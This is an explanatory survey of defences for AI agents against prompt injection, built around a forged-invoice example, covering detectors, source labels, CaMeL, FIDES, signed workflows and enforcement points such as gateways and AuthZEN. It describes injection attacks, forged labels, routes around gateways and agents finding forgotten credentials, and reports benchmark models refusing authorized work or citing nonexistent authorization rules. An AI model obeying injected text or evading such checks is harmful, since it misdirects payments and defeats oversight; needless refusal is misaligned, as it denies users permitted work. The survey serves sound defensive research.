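Rajagopalan and Rao dismiss existing filters as having "low or zero recall", meaning they catch few attacks or none. Rajagopalan works for a security company, and their paper proposes a cryptographic alternative. Liu's results do not support so broad a claim, since the filters Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender caught more than 70% of the attacks on both agent benchmarks with very few false positives. Rajagopalan and Rao's objection that developers have to keep extending these defences as new attacks appear is stronger.

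A screen is also easy to add, because it needs no change to the agent or its model, and it can stop attacks that people copy from one target to another. Suppose 3% of injected texts would mislead the model and a screen catches 80% of them. Then 3% × 0.2 = 0.6% of injected texts would get past the screen and mislead the model. This assumes the texts the screen misses are no more likely to mislead the model than the rest. That is reasonable for copied attacks, but an attacker targeting a particular company would look for text that does both.

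Liu therefore recommends combining a detector with defences that keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans actions. A company worried about blocking harmless text could also let the agent read flagged text but restrict what it does next. For example, the agent could finish reading a flagged invoice, but the company would hold any payment that follows until an employee has called the supplier on a number already on file.

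## Does it help to know who wrote the text?

Some attacks use exactly the same words as ordinary work, so a screen that reads only the words cannot catch them without also flagging the ordinary work. In an example from *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a user at a consulting firm tells an agent to read a memo and complete any tasks in it. The memo contains a request to email a client's contact list to a senior manager. The agent should send the list if the firm's head of strategy wrote the memo, but not if somebody outside the firm did.

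An identity system can supply the missing fact. The software that runs the agent can give the memo a source label that records who wrote it and whether the software has verified this. The model, or a separate check, can then treat the two copies differently.

### Four systems that leave out the sender

Siu and colleagues looked for this information in four related open-source systems that connect agents to chat channels and tools. They traced the code as it stood in late April 2026, so later versions may differ.

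| System | What it does with the sender's identity |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Works out whether the sender is the owner, but uses this only to block certain tools |
| NemoClaw | Uses OpenClaw's prompt unchanged and adds a list of chats that may reach the agent |
| SecLawAI | Gives the model a chat number and the sender's first name on Telegram, which the sender can change |
| IronClaw | Keeps a stable user identifier, but drops it before the message reaches the model |

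None of the four gives the model a stable identifier for the sender or a list of what the sender may do. Siu and colleagues also found no check that relates a tool call to the user's permissions or to the source of the text that prompted it. OpenClaw's developers chose this design because they intended it as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. The choice is reasonable as long as the assistant doesn't read other people's documents.

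### The same request in two settings

SudoBench tests whether models make better decisions when they have this information. It contains 135 pairs of scenarios, 45 in each of three groups. The two scenarios in a pair have the same request, document and tool but differ in one fact, so that the agent should act in one and refuse in the other.

| Group | What changes within a pair |
|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Whether the user has permission for the action they request |
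| Source label | Whether a verified colleague or an unverified outsider wrote the document |
| Scope check | Whether the session's permissions cover a request in a verified colleague's document |

Siu and colleagues use a measure called joint pass, which counts a pair as passed only if the model handles both halves correctly. A model that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero.

Siu and colleagues tested ten models in April and May 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The developers of all three have since released stronger models. Some runs included source labels, some included a list of the actions the session permits (a capability list), and some included both. They then calculated what would happen if software also blocked every unauthorized call.

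| Information and enforcement | Authorized requests completed | Unauthorized requests refused | Joint pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 61.0% | 40.1% | 5.8% |
| Source labels | 63.2% | 54.4% | 20.1% |
| Capability lists | 61.0% | 83.3% | 45.9% |
| Both | 62.9% | 85.6% | 49.3% |
| Both, with every unauthorized call blocked | 62.9% | 100% | 62.9% |

When a model gets neither input, the two halves of a pair look identical to it, so the 5.8% reflects only random variation in its answers. In 55% of pairs, the models carried out both halves.

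Source labels helped most in the group where authorship decided the answer, raising the joint pass rate from 6.2% to 49.6%. Adding the capability list lowered the rate slightly, to 46.2%, because the models then completed fewer of the authorized requests.

The models behind these averages differed widely. With both inputs, GPT-5.4 refused nearly every unauthorized request but completed only a third of the authorized ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests and refused only 32% of unauthorized ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest joint pass, at 64%.

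Two features of the test may make labels look more useful than they would be elsewhere. Labels for outsiders often included a note such as "origin unverified", so some models may have reacted to the note rather than the verification field. The correct answers also assume that a verified colleague is allowed to give the agent tasks. A company that allows only the user to do so would want the agent to refuse both copies of the memo.

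A label in a prompt is also text that the model must interpret, and an attacker can imitate it. Siu and colleagues put false labels and false grants of permission inside documents and left the genuine information in its proper place. The models followed the forgery in 25 of 300 runs. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants and MiniMax M2.7 accepted 6 of 15, while six models never followed a forgery. Each of those six had only 15 trials of each kind, too few to rule out a true failure rate as high as 18%. The forgeries were simple, and a determined attacker would probably do better.

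### Why blocking calls cannot finish the work

Software can block a model from sending a file it should not send, but it cannot supply a call that the model fails to make. To do that, it would have to read the memo, choose the tool and fill in the arguments itself, which is the work the company gave to the model. Blocking therefore raised refusals of unauthorized requests to 100%, but joint pass could not rise above 62.9%, the share of authorized requests that the models completed.

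To find out why models failed authorized requests, Siu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify 500 of the failures. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive, giving reasons such as "this is HR data". In 12%, the model claimed that an authorization was missing when nothing in its instructions supported this. The rest had other causes, such as confusion about the task, or were unclear. Capability lists sometimes led models to cite the data's sensitivity less often but misread the list more often.

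Some failures came from the test software, which supported only certain file reads and stopped each run after five turns. Without the runs that reached this limit, the models with both inputs would still have completed only 66.7% of authorized requests.

Once software blocks every unauthorized call, labels in the prompt matter much less. The models completed 61.0% of authorized requests with no labels, so perfect blocking alone would have given a joint pass of 61.0%, about two points lower than with both inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception, completing 32% of authorized requests without the extra information and 60% with it.

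Perfect blocking is fairly easy when the decision depends on permissions, because software can look them up in a list. The memo is harder because, to block that email, the software has to know which text led the model to write the call.

### Keeping outside text away from the planner

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, deals with this by keeping outside text away from the model that plans the work. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it divides the task between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads documents and extracts information from them, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program. For the invoice, the plan might be:

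```python
invoice = read_file("March invoice")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", invoice)
make_payment(amount=1200, currency="GBP", to_account=account)
```

The privileged model writes all three lines before anything opens the invoice. An instruction hidden in the invoice therefore can't add another payment or change the £1,200, but it can still change the value of `account`.

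For that reason, CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may read it. This record does a similar job to PAuth's signed envelopes, but it stays inside the software that runs the agent. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks the values against a policy and allows or refuses the call. Like PACT, such a policy could block any account number taken from an outside document, whether forged or genuine.

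Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL so that software can find such problems before the plan runs. They convert the program into a map of every path it could take and test the map against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. One of their rules covers payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule requires that whenever the agent sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. The invoice plan breaks this rule, so the software would reject it without reading a file or making a payment. The software would also return the path that broke the rule, which the privileged model can use to write a new plan. The new plan might look up the account in the company's supplier register, if the company has marked the register as trusted.

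The map does not track how many times a loop will run, so it includes some paths that could never occur. The checker may therefore reject a safe plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL (2025)* notes that CaMeL's plans use a subset of Python, whose flexible types and error handling also make programs hard to analyse in advance.

### Labels that spread

Microsoft researchers took a more flexible approach in FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Every piece of data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from several pieces takes the least trusted label among them:

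T ⊔ T = T  and  T ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining two labels, and the result is untrusted if either label is. A summary of nine internal reports and one untrusted web page is therefore untrusted. The conversation that the model reads also has a label. Once untrusted text enters it, every later decision by the model is untrusted, and a policy can block such a decision from triggering a payment.

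To avoid this, FIDES replaces untrusted text with the name of a variable. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or query an isolated model about it. The answer can be limited to yes or no, for example on whether an email contains a meeting request. This leaves an attacker very little room for instructions, so a policy may let the answer influence an action. The planning model can also open the variable and read the full text, but then it loses access to sensitive tools. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, identify this choice as the main difference from CaMeL, where the plan cannot depend on what a tool returns.

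Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. An ordinary agent without policy checks fell for 152 attacks. With the checks, they found no real successes for any design, although AgentDojo's scoring software counted three against FIDES. The checks had a large effect on harmless tasks, however:

| Harmless tasks completed | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
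|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Some of the losses occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or made incorrect or unnecessary tool calls. OpenAI's o1 did better, completing 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES. The policy caused other losses. Costa and colleagues report that many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, and that reading the file blocks most banking operations afterward. Even a better model could not finish those tasks without breaking the policy.

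The perfect security result might not carry over to the forged invoice. The policies in the test checked whether untrusted text had influenced the choice of tool, but not where the arguments came from. FIDES could put the invoice in a variable, have the isolated model extract the account number, and pass it to the payment tool unseen. The decision to pay would be trusted because it came from the user, but the money would go to the attacker. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy can also require trusted arguments. This would stop the forged number, with the same drawback as in CaMeL.

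### Counting the approvals that labels save

Sources differ on how much these designs reduce task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security (2025)* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, report that CaMeL, FIDES and similar designs reduce task completion by up to 30%. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it requires the protected agent to work without human help, while an unprotected agent in practice needs a person to approve its important actions. They therefore count how many approvals each design needs.

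By this measure, even basic label tracking helps. It reduced approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. The paper's own agent, Prudentia, also gives the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than existing designs. Without human help, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES. These figures come from runs without attacks and assume that a person would approve every held action in a successful task. They measure saved effort, not how well people judge the remaining requests.

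Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document, which changes its label to trusted. If a colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a user who recognizes the supplier's name on the invoice and endorses the file would also endorse the forged line, and the agent could then pay the attacker without asking again.

Microsoft has started to put these ideas into products. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent (2026)* announced FIDES in May as an experimental part of Microsoft's Agent Framework. Developers have to label each source of data themselves, and the framework treats a tool without a label as trusted. If a developer forgot to label the tool that reads invoices, the framework would treat the forged line as though the company had written it. But one untrusted item makes the rest of a run untrusted unless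 the developer removes it.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how MCP's metadata fields can carry labels alongside a tool call or its result. GitHub's MCP server can now label content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. Such labels would have marked the report titles in the Cline incident as untrusted, because any GitHub user could write them. But the label depends on where the text was stored, not on who wrote it, so if an employee pastes a customer's email into a private repository, the server would label the customer's words as trusted.

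### Signed calls and signed context

Labels are useful only if nobody can alter them on the way. In the authenticated workflows that Rajagopalan and Rao propose, every agent and tool has its own cryptographic key, and software checks signatures whenever a prompt, a tool call, a piece of data or the record of a conversation passes from one component to another. A signed call has three parts:

Invocation = (Args, Policy, MAC), where MAC = Sign(K, Args ‖ Policy)

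K is the caller's key, and ‖ means the software joins the arguments and the policy's name before signing them. The receiver checks the signature, confirms which policy applies, and tests the call against that policy. If an attacker changes the account number on the way to the bank or substitutes a looser policy, the signature becomes invalid.

The history of a session gets similar protection from a chain of fingerprints:

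hᵢ = Hash(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ stateᵢ ‖ sequenceᵢ)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing an early message would alter every later fingerprint. The sequence number stops an attacker from replaying an old call. The cryptography adds about 0.2 milliseconds per operation, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system stopped every attack in their own 174 test cases and blocked nothing legitimate. But signatures did not stop the prompt injections. In their example, a poisoned financial report leads the model to request a file of passwords. The request has a valid signature, because the genuine model made it, and is blocked by a rule against file names containing "credential". Their results therefore depend on somebody having written the right rule, as with any fixed rule on arguments. By "intent", which they say the system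 enforces, they mean company policy and not what a user asked for.

Attestations could help more directly with the invoice. Rajagopalan and Rao use this term for a tool's signed statement that it has completed a step. The payment policy could require an attestation that the supplier register contains this account number. The agent could not forge one, even if the invoice's text convinced it to pay.

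### When the label is right and the action is wrong

A verified author may still lack permission. For example, a head of strategy can write a genuine memo requesting something that the session does not allow. SudoBench's scope-check group covers this case, and source labels alone did not help there. The joint pass rate was 6.2% with neither labels nor capability lists, and 4.9% with labels alone. Capability lists raised it to 50.2%.

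An attacker may also control the author's account. Messages sent from a stolen mailbox would carry correct labels for as long as the attacker kept control of it. Siu and colleagues exclude attacks on identity verification from their tests, and Rajagopalan and Rao accept that a component with stolen keys can do anything its policy permits.

Honest authors can also pass on a stranger's words. In the Bankr theft, Grok's account posted the reply that moved the money, but the instruction came from somebody else. A label that names only the last author would not show this. Siu and colleagues suggest labels that record each step a request passed through, and separate labels for parts of a document with several authors, but SudoBench does not test either.

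For the invoice, the value of a source label depends on how the forged line got there:

| What the attacker did | What a correct label would show | Does it expose the forgery? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a fake invoice from another address | An unverified sender | Yes, if the company expects invoices from a verified address |
| Added a line to an invoice that the supplier had signed | A broken signature | Yes |
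| Took over the supplier's email account | The supplier, verified | No |
| Got an employee to forward a forged invoice | The employee, verified | No, unless the label also names the original sender |

The company cannot avoid the problem by ignoring outsiders, because the invoice has to come from one. The supplier is also normally the right party to say where its money should go. Costa and colleagues found that 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks required the agent to choose its actions based on what it read.

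A label is more useful here if it restricts what a value may be used for, rather than whether the agent may read the file. The agent could read the invoice, but the label on the account number would require the software to check that number against the supplier register before paying.

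## Where should the check sit, and what can it see from there?

The same rule can work well in one place but not in another, because the software applying it needs access to the data it compares. To compare the invoice's account number with the supplier register, for example, it needs both. The bank's payment server receives the account number but does not have the company's register, and the authorization server normally has neither when it issues the agent's token.

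There are five main places to check a payment. The authorization server can refuse to issue a token. A network gateway, a separate machine that traffic passes through, can stop a request. The software that runs the agent can hold a tool call before sending it. The tool server, here the bank's payment server, can refuse to carry out the call. A filter on the return path can change or withhold a result before the model reads it.

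### What each enforcement point receives

The table shows the usual arrangement. "Application state" means a service's own records, such as the bank's ledger.

| Enforcement point | User's message | Conversation | Arguments | Application state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization server | No | No | Only details the client declares in advance | No | No |
| Network gateway | If it can read traffic to the model | Whatever part the software sends | If it can read tool calls | Only what it looks up | If it can read replies |
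| Software that runs the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only what tools have returned | Yes |
| Tool server | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filter on the return path | Only if it is part of the agent's software | Only if it is part of the agent's software | Usually, for the call that produced the result | Only what it looks up | Yes |

Some designs change this by sending more information. For example, PAuth gives the bank the user's task, and Cisco's CASA gives the authorization server a short description of the task.

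Each enforcement point also has its own weaknesses:

| Enforcement point | What it can block | How it can be bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization server | Access to a whole service or kind of operation | The agent misuses a valid token, or uses a key that the server did not issue |
| Network gateway | Suspicious prompts, or calls that break a rule | The agent connects by another route, or the gateway cannot decode the traffic |
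| Software that runs the agent | Any call it is about to send | A user switches the check off, or an attacker alters the software |
| Tool server | Any call to its own service | The call satisfies the server's rules, or the agent does the harm through another service |
| Filter on the return path | Private data or injected text on its way to the model | The text arrives through an unfiltered tool |

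A gateway run by the company is probably the best place to check the account number on the forged invoice. The gateway receives the number and can look it up in the register, and a hijacked model cannot switch the gateway off. The bank could add its own check, such as whether this customer has paid the account before. A filter on the return path could screen the invoice when the agent fetches it, but it would receive the result of the payment too late to stop the money from leaving.

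Surapani and colleagues argue that each decision about a tool call should depend on both the agent's authority and the source of the content that prompted the call. Normally, only the software that runs the agent has access to information about that source, so it must send the other enforcement points a source label, an intent certificate or something similar.

### Deciding before the call exists

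Microsoft Entra, an identity service for companies, makes its main decision when an agent asks for a token. According to Microsoft, each token has one subject, the identity that receives it, and one audience, the service it is for. Entra's policy component, Conditional Access, applies policies to that pair whenever Entra issues or refreshes a token. For example, a company could require a second login check before a user connects an agent to email, or block agents that Entra rates as high-risk.

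Agents cannot complete some of the checks that people can, such as scanning a fingerprint. According to Microsoft, when an agent uses its own identity, Entra identifies the agent, finds the policies that apply, considers the agent's risk, and issues or refuses a token. Entra does not use prompts or tool arguments in this decision. If Entra issues a token, the target service validates it and makes its own decision about the request.

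If an agent acts on a user's behalf, as in the invoice example, the policies apply to the user, not to the agent. Some agents have their own user accounts, with a mailbox and access to chat. Administrators could easily miss these accounts, because neither a policy for "all users" nor a policy for agent identities covers them. An agent that reaches a service with an API key, a fixed secret that works like a password, bypasses Conditional Access.

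Okta, another identity company, has proposed an extension to OAuth called Cross Application Access. El Helou and colleagues describe it as a cryptographic way to link users, agents and applications. They point out that it does not compare an agent's access request with what the user originally asked for. They work for Cisco and are promoting a design that makes this comparison, but other tokens have the same limitation.

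### Reading encrypted traffic

Microsoft sells a filter that inspects prompts, but it is part of a network product, Entra Internet Access. Because Microsoft's identity service also has Entra in its name, people can easily assume that the identity service does the filtering.

Traffic to AI services is normally encrypted with TLS, so a gateway between the device and the service has to decrypt a prompt to inspect it, then encrypt it again. This works only if each device trusts a certificate that lets the gateway stand in for the AI service. Entradiff's *Protect enterprise generative AI apps with prompt injection protection* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records that since late August the instructions have let companies choose between a Microsoft-managed certificate and their own. Companies also have to install Microsoft's software on their devices and send the devices'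 internet traffic through Microsoft's service. Microsoft's *Verify Global Secure Access Readiness for AI Workloads* states that all of Microsoft's network controls for AI depend on this inspection.

The identity service selects which users are covered, and the filter scans their prompts. According to Microsoft, an administrator writes a policy for scanning prompts and adds it to a security profile. A Conditional Access policy then determines which users the profile applies to. The filter extends Prompt Shields, a detector from Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

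Microsoft claims that the filter provides "consistent protection across all AI apps", but its documentation for the preview version, then called Prompt Shield, listed several exceptions:

- It scanned text but not files.
- It did not support apps that encode requests in web addresses, such as Gemini.
- It cut off prompts after 10,000 characters.

In the preview version, the filter would not have protected a user who uploaded the invoice as a file. An attacker could probably also have hidden an instruction after the first 10,000 characters of a long text. For an app that Microsoft did not already support, the administrator had to specify where in each request the prompt appears. If the administrator specified only the user's message, the filter would presumably have missed text that came from a tool. Microsoft may have removed some of these limits since.

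Microsoft's gateway can also receive tool calls, since companies can route traffic from Copilot Studio agents through it, including calls to MCP servers. The policies Microsoft lists for this traffic block certain categories of website, known threats and certain file transfers. A payment to the wrong account would pass all of them because the bank's website is legitimate.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore checks arguments at the gateway with its Cedar policy engine, which is separate from the login that identifies the user.

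### Checks inside the agent's software

The software that runs the agent has the user's message, the documents and the proposed call in one place, and it does not have to decrypt anything. Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review both work here. Companies often combine such a judge with other controls, as Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, reports of three customers:

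- At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers use fixed rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders.
- Gusto, a business software company, sends its MCP traffic through a proxy that restricts tools and inspects prompts.
- At Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

A team at Gusto found that auto mode had refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the judge is useful without getting in the way. The figure does not show how many refusals were correct, and most could have been mistakes if dangerous actions are rare. Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the earlier default. This shows that users save time but gives little information about safety.

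The main weakness of this position is that outsiders have to trust the check. The bank cannot tell whether the company's software judged the payment or somebody had switched it off. The company could attach a confidence score, but the bank could not know what the score meant. A bank that wants assurance has to run its own check or ask for signed evidence.

### Can the arguments reach a decision service?

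AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation standard, lets a gateway or tool server check with a separate decision service whether a call may proceed. The final version of the standard, *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), defines a request with four parts: the subject (who is acting), the action, the resource it affects, and optional context. The service returns true or false and can add a reason.

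The standard does allow a request to include tool arguments as additional properties of the action, and it mentions the action's parameters as an example. In a request to extend a library loan, the properties include the length of the extension.

The standard does not explain how to turn an MCP tool call into such a request. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, propose a way to do this called COAZ, for "Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN". It works as follows:

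1. The tool server adds a mapping to the tool's description. The mapping specifies which arguments and which parts of the access token go into the request.
2. The agent calls the tool.
3. The gateway or the tool server uses the mapping to build the request and sends it to the decision service.
4. If the answer is true, the call goes ahead. If it is false, the gateway or server returns an error and does not run the tool.

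For the invoice payment, the request might look like this:

```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "the user" },
  "action": { "name": "make_payment" },
  "resource": { "type": "account", "id": "the company's account" },
  "context": {
    "agent": "the agent's software",
    "amount": 1200,
    "target_account": "number copied from the invoice file"
  }
}
```

The decision service could look up the target account in the supplier register and refuse the payment, but only if the mapping includes the account number.

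A mapping can lose information. In Tulshibagwale and Olivier's example of a transfer, the mapping passes on the recipient's account but replaces the amount with a label, "high" for anything above 10,000 and "standard" for everything else. With that mapping, the decision service could stop the forged account number but could not distinguish £1,450 from £1,200. The tool server supplies the mapping, so the server's developers partly determine which rules a customer can enforce.

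A company could also add other facts to the context, such as the limits from an intent certificate. AuthZEN would deliver those limits to the decision service, but it leaves the policy to whoever runs the service. It therefore makes semantic verification easier to connect to existing systems, but does not perform the verification.

COAZ is still unfinished. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced in June that its working group had adopted the proposal as an official draft. In July, *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) presented two new drafts, a general framework and a version for MCP. The MCP version includes default mappings, so a gateway can check basic messages even if nobody has written a mapping for the tool.

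IETF's draft *AuthZEN Token Issuance* (2026) covers questions put to the decision service when a token is issued, such as whether the subject may obtain a certain type of token for a certain service. A check at that point usually cannot examine the arguments of later calls, because they do not exist yet.

*AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) deals with refusals that somebody could lift. The gateway could refuse the payment and ask an employee for approval, and the employee could phone the supplier to check whether its account had really changed. Even if the employee approves, the refusal stays in force until the decision service evaluates the call again. This is safer than letting an approval release the payment directly, because the service can apply its other rules to the current facts.

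### What NIST assigns to identity systems

The cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has taken up the same question. In February it published a concept paper for comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Most of the proposal concerns familiar tasks: identifying agents, managing their permissions, linking them to users and recording what they do. The standards under consideration include MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE.

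The proposal would also track where user prompts and other input came from, so that a policy can take the source into account when an agent tries to act. That would be close to source labels. Otherwise the paper mostly poses questions about intent and prompt injection. One is "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?" Others are how to log that intent in a tamper-proof record and how to limit the damage after an injection.

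Booth and colleagues limit the initial project to companies that control their own agents and systems, and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. A bank that receives calls from its customers' agents may therefore have to wait for later work.

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on the public comments, gave identity systems a fairly traditional role. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to the user or system that operates it, and short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. The post names three ways to make permissions more precise: Rich Authorization Requests, AuthZEN, and Transaction Tokens, which carry details of an authorization from one agent or service to the next. It does not propose that identity systems read prompts or judge whether an action fits a request.

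NIST also warns of approval fatigue. It mentions "flight plans", in which a user approves a set of actions in advance, as one way to reduce the number of prompts. A plan approved before the agent opens the invoice would not include the account number.

The post is advice, not a formal NIST guideline. The centre hopes to produce a practice guide with working examples, which could be more specific about prompts and provenance.

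### Delay and streamed text

Every check adds delay. As an illustration, if an agent makes 50 calls one after another and a model judge takes two seconds on each, the task takes 100 seconds longer. A fixed rule that takes five milliseconds per call would add a quarter of a second. This difference is why companies often use rules for most calls and save the judge for risky ones. An engineer at Nuro built a similar early tool that used a small model to approve routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. It approved about 90% of actions automatically.

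AuthZEN reduces delay by letting an enforcement point send several questions in one message. For example, an agent needs permission to read the original and to write the copy when it copies a file. One message can cover both, and under COAZ the tool runs only if both answers are true.

Streamed text is harder to check. Many AI services send an answer a few words at a time so that the user does not have to wait for all of it. A filter can hold the text until it is complete, which makes the user wait, or pass it on in pieces and risk recognizing a password after half of it has been sent. Streaming causes less trouble for tool calls, because the software has to wait for the complete arguments anyway before it can run the tool.

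### Who keeps the conversations

A gateway that decrypts prompts can also log them. The log would help investigators after a wrong payment, but it would contain private conversations and any passwords users pasted by mistake. It would be an attractive target for thieves, and staff might reasonably object to it.

For most payments, a company may only need to store the arguments, the decision, the policy version and a cryptographic fingerprint of the user's message instead of the message itself. If there is a dispute, the user can produce the message and the company can confirm that it matches the fingerprint. However, someone who obtains the log could guess short messages such as "pay the March invoice" and compare their fingerprints with the stored ones. The company could prevent this by adding a secret random value to each message before fingerprinting it.

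The choice of enforcement point also affects how many organizations receive private text. A judge inside the agent's software can use text the software already has, but if the judge runs on another company's servers, the software has to send the text there. A network filter also gives the gateway's operator access to the text. An AuthZEN request may contain only a few arguments, but even these can show whom a company pays and how much.

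### Tools outside the gateway

A gateway cannot check calls that do not pass through it. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Employees can easily connect an agent to one of these without telling the security team. Agents can also find routes around the gateway. NIST warns that an agent may discover forgotten credentials or exploit a weakness to get more access, and an agent that can run commands may not need an MCP tool.

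A list of approved agents helps a company find its agents, but does not by itself route their traffic through a check. Microsoft (2026) reports that organizations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its management platform, since May. Administrators still have to turn on routing for Copilot Studio traffic separately.

The most reliable remedy is to keep the real credential at the gateway, as Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement does. If the bank accepts only a key that the gateway holds, it will refuse an agent that connects directly. This works for a company's own bank account but is less practical for public websites or services where employees have personal logins.

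### When the check itself fails

If a decision service stops responding, the system can block every call until the service recovers (failing closed) or let calls through unchecked (failing open). COAZ requires failing closed. The gateway or tool server must not run the tool if it cannot reach the decision service or build a valid request from the mapping. AuthZEN also treats an error in an individual evaluation as a refusal.

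A COAZ system can fail open without anyone noticing. If neither the gateway nor the tool server reads the mapping, no AuthZEN check takes place, and the call depends on whatever other controls exist, such as OAuth scopes. Tulshibagwale and Olivier recommend confirming that something on the path reads the mapping for every call.

A check that fails closed, blocking requests it can't inspect, can also block legitimate work. The preview version of Microsoft's prompt filter blocked further requests once traffic reached a rate limit, so a busy agent might have stopped its own work. With a similar limit at a payment gateway, an attacker could delay a company's payroll by flooding the gateway with requests. But if the gateway failed open, allowing requests it hadn't checked, the same flood would get a forged payment through.

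A company can set a different outage rule for each kind of action. It might let agents keep reading ordinary files during an outage but hold all payments, because a transfer is hard to reverse. When the service recovers, the gateway should check each held payment again before releasing it, since an employee may have already paid the invoice by hand.
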